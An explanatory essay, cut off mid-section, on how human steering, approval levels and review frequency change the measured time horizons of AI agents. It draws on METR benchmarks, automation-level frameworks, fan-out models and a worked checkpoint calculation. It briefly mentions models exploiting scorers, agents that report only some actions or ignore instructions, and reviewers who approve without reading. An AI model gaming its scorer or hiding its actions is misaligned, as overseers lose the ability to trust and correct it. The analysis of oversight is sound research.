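# How human steering changes the measured autonomy of AI systems

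## What a time horizon measures and how people steer AI systems

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do it, that the system has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in September 2025, the time horizon is about 2 hours on a benchmark, about 3.5 hours when customers send the model single requests through its programming interface (the API), and about 19 hours when people work with it in chat. The model is the same each time, so the nearly tenfold difference must come from the tasks, the way of measuring, or the people involved.

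The 2-hour figure is a time horizon in the strict sense because a testing organisation set the tasks and nobody helped the AI system with them. The other two figures are effective task horizons. Anthropic estimated them from records of real use, where people choose their own tasks and, in chat, can steer the work as it goes.

### From timed humans to a 50% point

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the hardest take up to 30 hours. One task that takes about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, where the programmer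 has to infer the conversion rules from examples.

Professionals with about five years' experience on average then did the tasks while being timed, making more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timed attempts and estimated the duration. The human times leave out failed attempts, even though only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

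Next, the AI system attempts each task about eight times. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. An automatic scorer grades each run as a success or failure. For tasks with a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at roughly human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

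$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each system. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of estimates, puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes from METR's evaluation that its 80% horizon is 25 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so *β* × ln(137/25) = ln 4, and *β* is about 0.81. The formula then predicts a success rate of about 66% on a one-hour task and about 26% on an eight-hour task. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds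 of success by roughly 0.57, so the predicted success rate falls gradually, without a sharp drop at 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5 can still fail often on tasks shorter than that.

The curve is also an average over tasks, and it describes individual tasks badly. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern when they refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs with the fitted probabilities. Much of what makes a task hard for a particular model is unrelated to how long the task takes a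 person.

The refit also showed a kink in how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a jump in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All three Sonnet 4.5 figures are above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the kink does not explain why they differ.

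### Human time, running time and attention

A 2-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the AI system works. According to METR, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go.

How long a system runs unattended has no fixed relation to its time horizon, even when a developer reports a whole day of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the system changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and by sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also lengthen a run, and may stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty.

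People also spend time attending to an AI system, which METR's horizon tests set at zero. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR pilot, limited that time instead. It gave each participant eight hours of "active human time" to speed up a script that trains a language model further, and randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight.

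Suppose an engineer would need eight hours to rebuild a piece of software, a system does it in 50 minutes, and the person who asked for it spends 20 minutes reading drafts and pointing out mistakes. An effective task horizon counts this as a success on an eight-hour task. The figure does not reflect the person's 20 minutes, even if the work would have failed without that help.

### What the tests hold fixed

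METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The human testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and start with no prior context, so a two-hour task is one that takes a competent newcomer two hours. When Kwa and colleagues took real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained that code, and the AI results were consistent with the contractors' times. If those ratios held generally, an expert who already knew the work would finish a two-hour task in about 7 to 24 minutes. Anyone who estimates human times from chat records has to choose which human to imagine, and that choice alone could change the estimate by about as much as the gap between 2 and 19 hours.

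The kind of task matters at least as much. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Within software, systems do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that lack clear feedback or require them to find information they weren't given.

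No human takes part during a run, so the system gets no answers, hints or warnings while it works. Human judgement does affect the benchmark figure before and after the run. METR's staff first try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They test the model on a small set of practice tasks, pick a scaffold that suits it and fix failures that seem to come from the set-up. (The choice of scaffold can change a score even when no person is involved.) They then launch six independent runs per task, down from eight in the original paper, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs that got their score by exploiting the scorer without doing the work.

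Very long tasks show most clearly what this leaves open. Kwa asked whether a system with a three-year time horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole project with no feedback. Kwa says the question has no right answer, because "we have no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human". The same difficulty arises with much shorter tasks. Few employees spend 19 hours on a task without asking anyone anything, so even the human work used for comparison at that length usually includes some steering.

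### The measurements in late 2026, and how far to trust them

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has more open-ended tasks and some far longer than any in the old one, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sonnet 4.5 is now far behind the frontier, so its figures are useful mainly for comparison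 with each other.

Progress looks weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same summary describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design and models from a year earlier as clearly below it. These findings seem to conflict, but perhaps the bar was lower than what a working researcher would want. OpenAI similarly reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. If models are weakest where no program can check the answer, human corrections probably help most there, but these results do not test that.

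The error bars are wide, especially for the strongest models. In January METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) then enlarged the task suite, which brought the upper limit down to 2.3 times the estimate. The interval widened again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the specific number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Strong models pass nearly every task, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of very long ones. The human times for those tasks are also uncertain. In the January suite, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has warned on its page since May that measurements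 above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite, so a horizon of a working week depends heavily on the tasks added in November.

Some errors would not show up in the intervals. In March, METR (2026) found and corrected a curve-fitting setting that had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The trend is much more reliable than individual models' horizons or comparisons between them.

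Kwa says the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. By that rule of thumb, the difference between 2 hours and 3.5 hours for Sonnet 4.5 may be just noise. The difference between 2 hours and 19 hours is too large for sampling error in the benchmark alone to explain. The other possible causes are the choice of tasks, the choice of imagined human, and steering.

### How a person steers the work

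An intervention is any act by a person, after the work has begun, that changes what the system does next. Steering is all the interventions in a task, including their number, their timing and how much information they carry. A turn is the system's work between two human inputs, so a METR run is a single turn, however many actions the system takes. Outside such tests, people can affect the result in several ways, some of them before or after the work itself.

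- Writing the specification settles what counts as finished. METR's task designers do this once, carefully, before any run. In chat the first request may be vague, and the person may rewrite it after seeing a poor draft, at which point it becomes an intervention.
- Splitting the task can turn a long job into several short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and someone who cuts a 20-hour project into separate one-hour pieces has done something similar. It works only if the pieces come apart. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, and there the person who does the splitting has to keep track of the whole.
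- Approving steps means that the system waits for permission before it acts. In the 98-action run with the misdirected message, a person would have needed to approve only two actions to cover everything that reached the outside world.
- Answering questions supplies context that the system lacks, such as which of two customers the request meant. METR's tasks are supposed to contain everything necessary, and nobody is there to ask.
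- Correcting ranges from "that total looks wrong" to pasting in working code. At the far end the person has done the hard part.
- Interrupting stops a run that has gone astray. Of 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model that Kwa and colleagues examined, 12 failed because the model kept repeating actions that did not work. For OpenAI's later o1 the commonest failure was giving up too soon, in 16 of 32 runs. A bystander might have rescued some of these with one line of text and no expertise, though nobody tried.
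- Choosing among outputs helps when the system sometimes succeeds. On GPT-5's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a person who could always spot a good result among many attempts would raise the success rate from about a half to at most about two thirds, because on the remaining third there is never a good result to spot.

A count of interventions can mislead because a click on "approve" and a pasted-in solution each count as one. Kwa also argues that a better model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more of a person's time.

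## Frameworks that divide autonomy into levels

A level of automation is a step on a scale that specifies which parts of a task the machine does and which the human does. These scales describe that division of work, which is one difference between a METR run and a chat, rather than how long a task a system can finish. The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report on underwater robots, and most later ones were developed either to extend it or in reaction against it.

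### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off seabed jobs by itself, so the practical option was supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed. With an experimental MIT system from the same period, an operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, then run the sequence with one button. Pulling on the control stick restored manual control.

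The ten levels range from fully manual to fully automatic work. The table paraphrases the usual textbook version. The examples involve a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) and the task of removing unused code.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | The programmer finds and deletes the code |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every function that could go |
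| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends a deletion, which the programmer makes |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Shows the deletion and waits for a click |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Deletes after 30 seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Deletes, then lists the changes |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Deletes and keeps a log |
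| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Mentions only some deletions |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Deletes regardless of instructions |

From level 6 upwards, the system goes ahead if the person says nothing. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, which matters a lot to a supervisor but doesn't affect the quality of the work.

Asking Claude for code in a chat and pasting the answer into a program is roughly level 4. A METR run is around level 7 or 8, because nobody approves the model's actions and staff can read the record later. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 19-hour figure comes from the chat setting and its 2-hour figure from METR, so treating a longer task length as a sign of more autonomy would rank the two settings in the wrong order.

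A single scale also doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The aim was to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

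Suppose a coding agent can open files freely, and its scaffold has two settings. In one, a person approves every edit and command. In the other, the software approves them automatically. One reasonable rating is:

| Function | A person approves each action | Automatic approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | High: the agent searches and reads the files | High |
| Analysing it | High: the agent diagnoses the fault | High |
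| Choosing an action | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Carrying it out | High: the agent makes the edit itself after a click | High |

The same model with the same tools has a different level of autonomy in each setting, but for only one of the four functions. The person who approves edits doesn't check the analysis in either setting, so they can approve an edit based on a wrong diagnosis if the edit looks sensible.

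### Why independence from people says little on its own

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) scores a system on its independence from humans, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. To explain why independence is not enough, the paper gives the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a wash cycle but which nobody thinks of as highly autonomous. An ant and a robot vehicle could both get the top score for independence, but their other two scores would differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored the framework, which military and civilian specialists developed in 17 workshops from 2003 to 2007. They started with "autonomy levels" and later renamed the central concept "contextual autonomous capability".

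In these terms, METR's benchmark fixes independence at the maximum, keeps the environment fairly tidy and varies the mission. In real use, all three can vary at once. Kwa's coffee estimate suggests that the environment alone can make a huge difference.

The summary table in ALFUS links a machine's independence to the share of time a person spends interacting with it. Remote control scores 0. Around a score of 1, the person makes the decisions and interacts with the machine 66 to 95% of the time. Around 4, the person approves decisions and interacts 36 to 65% of the time. Around 7, the person only sets strategic goals and interacts 6 to 35% of the time. At 10, the share approaches zero.

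This measure works poorly for fast software. In the earlier example of the rebuilt software, the person is involved for 20 of 70 minutes, or 29%, so the system scores around 7. If a faster version did its part in 5 minutes, the person's share would rise to 80% and the score would drop to around 1, even though the system needed exactly the same help.

Combining the scores causes more problems. Huang and colleagues describe three possible designs whose scores for mission, environment and independence are 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. All three sum to 15, but a buyer who needs a machine for difficult missions would not treat them as interchangeable. The working group agreed that a single index is over-simplified. Even an average can mislead, because a machine with poor perception probably can't carry out complex tactics, however well it scores on them.

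The scoring arithmetic was also unfinished. In a worked example from a reconnaissance mission, one subtask scores 6 on a measure with a weight of 1 and 8 on a measure with a weight of 1.2, which gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. With those weights, two scores of 10 would average 11 on a scale that stops at 10. Huang and colleagues list as an open question whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

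They also left open whether human help changes the complexity of the mission. One argument in the workshops was that people and machines break a task down differently, so human help makes it a different mission. The opposing argument was that the mission's requirements stay the same whether a person or a machine meets them. Calculating an effective task horizon requires assuming something like the second argument.

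### The dispute over single scales

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. By 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted the US military to stop using them. Its report on autonomy argued that levels focus designers' attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together. They also wrongly suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A drone, for example, might fly itself to an area and then wait for a person to choose what to photograph.

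*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, published by Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues in 2013, counts among its myths the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels provide a scientific basis for planning autonomous systems. The paper separates self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can manage by itself, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. A coding agent with automatic approval is highly self-directed, however well or badly it programs. The paper also rejects the idea that a machine can take a person's place without changing the rest of the work.

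EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that critics had complained that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and do not address the right design question. David Kaber, who has studied levels of automation since the 1990s, responded in a 2018 journal issue on the subject, partly by revising the scales. For example, Kaber proposed that "conditional automation" in cars should involve more human interaction than it does on the industry's standard scale.

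Kaber also questioned the evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning, human-factors researchers who replied to Kaber, agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. All three wanted fewer artificial experiments and more work on the problems facing designers of real systems.

Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-function model, defended levels because they are useful for making predictions. Across laboratory experiments, more automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. If this also holds for AI agents, human help will be least reliable after a long stretch in which the system hasn't needed any. This seems a good reason to keep some ordering of more and less automation, but it gives little support for assigning each machine a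 single number, because the prediction depends on which function the machine has taken over.

Frameworks can also grade what the person does. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) sorts interventions by mental effort. With a self-parking car, the easiest intervention is to pause it while some children walk past. Temporarily taking over the steering takes more effort, and adjusting how far from a tree the car should turn takes still more. This kind of scale would distinguish clicking "approve" from rewriting a specification. Herrmann also thinks interventions should be exceptional, and that a system that routinely needs them should be reconfigured or replaced. This advice suits parking better than chat, because people using chat often work out what they want by correcting drafts.

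### Levels for AI agents

People who write about AI agents use "autonomy" to mean different things. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of an agent. They treat autonomy as one of five dimensions and define it as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it an ability.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to define progress towards artificial general intelligence. It rates a system's ability, meaning its performance and generality, separately from its autonomy, meaning the role it plays for the user. The roles run from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater ability makes the higher roles possible, but people may still prefer a lower one.

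Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the separation sharper. They define autonomy as the extent to which a system's developers designed it to operate without user involvement. For them, autonomy is a design decision, and developers can change it while the model, its tools and its environment stay the same. They name their five levels after the role of the user, so "consultant" here means the human, whereas for Morris and colleagues it means the AI. Feng and colleagues illustrate every level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

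- As an operator (level 1), the user plans and runs the work. The system suggests search terms or completes code as the user goes along.
- As a collaborator (level 2), the user shares the planning and the work. The user might hand over the reading, keep the data analysis, and take over any part that goes wrong.
- As a consultant (level 3), the user gives preferences and advice while the system leads. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit its output directly.
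- As an approver (level 4), the user hears from the system only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off. It picks a format for the report and asks for a yes or no.
- As an observer (level 5), the user can read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

A METR run corresponds to the observer level. In chat, the same model's user could be an operator, a collaborator or a consultant. The role varies between users, and sometimes one user's role changes from hour to hour.

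Feng and colleagues argue that the separation matters for judging risk. Suppose one system can earn money by itself, and another fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve". A test with no human involvement would rate only the first as dangerous, although the risks are similar in practice.

### Granting autonomy and sustaining it

The claim that autonomy is separable from capability holds up well when a developer wants to restrict a system, since even the most capable one can be made to ask permission before every step. But removing the approvals only permits a system to work alone, and doesn't give it the ability to succeed. At the observer level, GPT-5 would fail roughly three out of four eight-hour tasks, going by its fitted curve.

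Feng and colleagues say that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, but they warn that small errors can compound when nobody intervenes. So the highest level of autonomy a system can sustain depends on the task and on how often it has to succeed. The ALFUS group similarly proposed that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the machine's capability.

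Feng and colleagues propose a test called assisted evaluation, which measures this sustainable level. The evaluator first runs the system on a task with no user. If the system reaches a chosen success threshold, it gets level 5. If it fails, a standby user, who can be a person or another AI system, starts giving approvals and rejections. In later rounds the user adds advice, then collaboration, until the system passes. The result is the least help the system needs to reach the threshold. A better model would need less help, so the test largely measures capability, even though Feng and colleagues present it as a way to evaluate autonomy separately.

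The procedure also assumes that more help never hurts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it could, for example when the material is too complex for the user to follow and the user's input introduces errors. The result also depends on who is helping. An expert who rejects every wrong proposal does a lot to steer the work, while a novice with the same two buttons may add almost nothing.

They also suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which a system may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would have to show that the system stays at or below that level. A certificate would therefore be evidence that the system asks for human input when it is supposed to, but not that it does good work at the certified level.

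### When approval becomes a formality

An AI system's level of autonomy in practice can also differ from the level in its settings, because the people involved may stop paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its scale for AI agents at banks and similar firms. At T0, the system can only read and suggest. At T1, it performs single actions on request. At T2, it carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, it works without approvals, and software blocks anything outside its limits.

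Hsu and colleagues give the example of a T2 system that prepares loan applications and pauses before it writes anything to the bank's records. If the loan officers click "approve" each time without reading, the system would count as T3, whatever its settings. They call the boundary between T2 and T3 behavioural, meaning it depends on what the approvers actually do.

Long before language models, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out the irony that even highly automated systems need people to supervise and adjust them. Hsu and colleagues draw on Bainbridge and later experiments to argue that people who monitor a competent system tend to become slow, disengaged and quick to approve. A more reliable system probably makes this worse, because reviewers rarely find anything to reject.

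To detect reviewers who approve without looking, Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Very fast approvals of long changes are suspicious, but rejection rates are harder to interpret. If a system makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 actions, there is about a 13% chance that 200 actions in a row contain no mistake (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A perfect reviewer would then approve all 200, just like someone who never looked. This also limits what we can learn about steering from usage records, because 200 approvals might involve a lot of human judgement or none.

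Planted errors are a clearer test of whether a reviewer is checking proposals. Hsu and colleagues propose that a firm occasionally insert a wrong but harmless proposal, intercept it before it takes effect, and record whether the reviewer catches it. A careful reviewer should catch most of 20 planted errors, while someone who approves everything will catch none. Reviewers who know about the test may pay more attention than usual, so the result could still overstate how carefully they normally review.

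Calling a T2 system T3 because people approve its actions without checking them may also give it too much credit. A real T3 system identifies the cases where it is uncertain and requests human review of those. A system built for T2 requests review of every action in the same way, so one dangerous action among 200 looks like the rest. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage when particular hazards or regulatory triggers come up, which would partly make up for the T2 system's failure to flag the cases that need attention. They also think a well-designed T4 system that fails safely may be safer than a T3 system with unreliable human backup. By that reasoning, a bank might sometimes do better to remove an approval button that nobody uses properly, provided it first puts hard limits in the software.

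## How intervention frequency changes the longest task a system can finish

Robotics researchers measured how often a robot needs human attention long before anyone estimated time horizons, because they wanted one operator to run several robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called robots that need no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They wanted robots that accomplish a lot with little human attention, so their measures describe what happens between one intervention and the next. METR's tests allow no interventions, so they don't measure this.

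### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

A machine's neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time (IT) is how long the person must then attend to it to bring its performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is the time it takes to reach the next obstacle or turning point. The robot has a shorter neglect time where obstacles are denser, so neglect time depends on the task as well as the machine, just as a time horizon does.

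Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, showed how to estimate neglect time and interaction time from experiments with a single robot. They gave the operator a second task, then tracked how the robot's performance declined while the operator was busy and recovered afterwards. Performance can keep falling after the operator returns, because the operator needs time to work out what the robot has been doing. Neglect time is how long the robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, so setting a higher standard shortens it.

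Fan-out (FO) is the number of machines one person can supervise at once. Each machine needs IT minutes of attention in every cycle of IT + NT minutes, so it uses up a fraction IT/(IT + NT) of the person's time. The number of machines that fit is one divided by that fraction:

$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Crandall and colleagues explain the "+ 1" with a picture. If three interactions fit into the time one robot can be left alone, the person can look after three other robots as well as the original, for a total of four.

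If a coding agent works acceptably for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, its fan-out, the maximum number of such agents one person can supervise, is 45/5 + 1 = 10. With ten agents, the person would be busy for all 50 minutes of every cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the person could handle seven agents.

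The formula also assumes that the person responds immediately. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT), during which a machine needs help but isn't getting any:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each agent waits 10 minutes per cycle, fan-out falls from 10 to 45/(5 + 10) + 1 = 4. Some of the waiting comes from queues, when two agents need help at once. The rest occurs because the person hasn't noticed the problem, such as when a coding agent's question sits in an unwatched window.

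In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones that had to hit targets on a schedule. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67% in the busier sessions, depending on the software. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough, but the reduction was large even for the most automated version, at 36%. That version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

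Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. Its users spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that its newer model predicts fan-out more accurately than the usual models based on neglect time.

Neglect time is also a poor measure of ability by itself because it is clock time, whereas a time horizon is in human working time. If the 45-minute agent ran twice as fast and made the same mistakes at the same points, its neglect time would halve and its fan-out would fall to 5.5, even though each five minutes of attention would still produce as much work. Olsen and Goodrich note the reverse, that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. They also found that users often notice a problem, such as the robot wandering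 into a dead end, and step in before the robot detects it. Users who don't trust the robot are likely to step in even sooner, so neglect time measured in real use partly reflects the user's trust.

### A worked example with checkpoints

Fan-out assumes that a person can always bring a machine back to an acceptable level of performance. Success on a single long task depends on the system reaching the end without an uncorrected error. A simple model of failure lets us calculate how much regular checking helps.

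Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% time horizon as its half-life. A system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

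This model fits METR's early data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one fitted parameter instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference between the predicted and measured ratios to be within the margin of error.

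The example below is an illustration and doesn't describe any real system. It makes these assumptions:

- The system has a 2-hour horizon and a constant failure rate.
- A reviewer checks each segment of the work, spots every failure and never rejects good work.
- A failed segment gets one retry, starting from the last approved state, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.
- The whole task succeeds only if every segment does.

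With 1-hour segments, the calculation has three steps:

1. One attempt at a segment succeeds with probability 2^(−1/2) = 0.707.
2. Both attempts fail with probability (1 − 0.707)² = 0.086, so the segment succeeds with probability 0.914.
3. A task of *n* segments succeeds with probability 0.914ⁿ. This equals one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.914 = 7.7, so the horizon is 7.7 hours.

For segments of *L* hours, the same steps give

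$$p = 2^{-L/2}, \qquad q = 1-(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{horizon} = L\,\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}$$

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *q* is the chance that the segment succeeds with a retry available.

The table gives two estimates of the human time required. One assumes that each check takes 5 minutes, regardless of segment length. The other assumes 5 minutes per hour of work in the segment, because longer segments give the reviewer more to read. The reviewer doesn't check retries, since no further attempt is allowed. Some segment counts are fractions because they are calculated for a success rate of exactly 50%.

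| Segment length | One attempt succeeds | Segment succeeds with a retry | Checks | 50% horizon | Human minutes, at 5 per check | Human minutes, at 5 per hour of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | – | – | 0 | 2.0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 50.0% | 75.0% | 2.4 | 4.8 hours | 12 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 70.7% | 91.4% | 7.7 | 7.7 hours | 39 | 39 |
| 30 minutes | 84.1% | 97.5% | 27.0 | 13.5 hours | 135 | 68 |
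| 20 minutes | 89.1% | 98.8% | 57.9 | 19.3 hours | 289 | 96 |
| 1 hour, half of failures caught | 70.7% | 81.1% | 3.3 | 3.3 hours | 17 | 17 |

A model with a 2-hour horizon could reach a 19-hour horizon without being changed if someone checked it 58 times. At 5 minutes per check, that would take nearly five hours of human attention, and the model would still fail the task half the time.

Splitting the task without checking each segment doesn't improve the chance of success. Two 1-hour segments both succeed with probability 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5, the same as one 2-hour task. Checking only at the end and allowing one retry of the whole task would give a horizon of about 3.5 hours. Frequent checks help because they catch a failure before the system builds much more work on it, and because each segment gets its own retry.

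The returns diminish quickly. Going from 1-hour to half-hour segments multiplies the horizon by 1.75 but the number of checks by 3.5. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a more optimistic model, in which small errors accumulate as the system works and a person corrects them often enough to keep the work within a set tolerance of what they wanted. The number of checks then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The same would be true of the checkpoint example if the reviewer could order as many retries as necessary. With only one retry, a longer task has more chances for a segment to fail twice, so the segments have to get shorter.

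Unevenly spaced checks also make better use of a reviewer's time when some steps are riskier than others. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to put checks to minimise the total time spent confirming the work, finding the first error, correcting it and redoing what followed. In their five-step example, the first two steps have a 70% chance of success and the last three have 85 to 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, skipping step 4 because a check there would take more time than it saved.

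When 48 people supervised simulated agents with planted errors, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with this kind of schedule and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The schedule reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early, but made almost no difference when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. This fits the reasoning behind the checkpoint example, since early errors have the most work built on them. But the agents were simulated and the tasks had only 8 to 16 steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about day-long projects.

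### What happens if the reviewer misses failures

Suppose the reviewer catches only half of the failures. With 1-hour segments, a segment succeeds if the first attempt works, or if it fails, the reviewer notices and the retry works:

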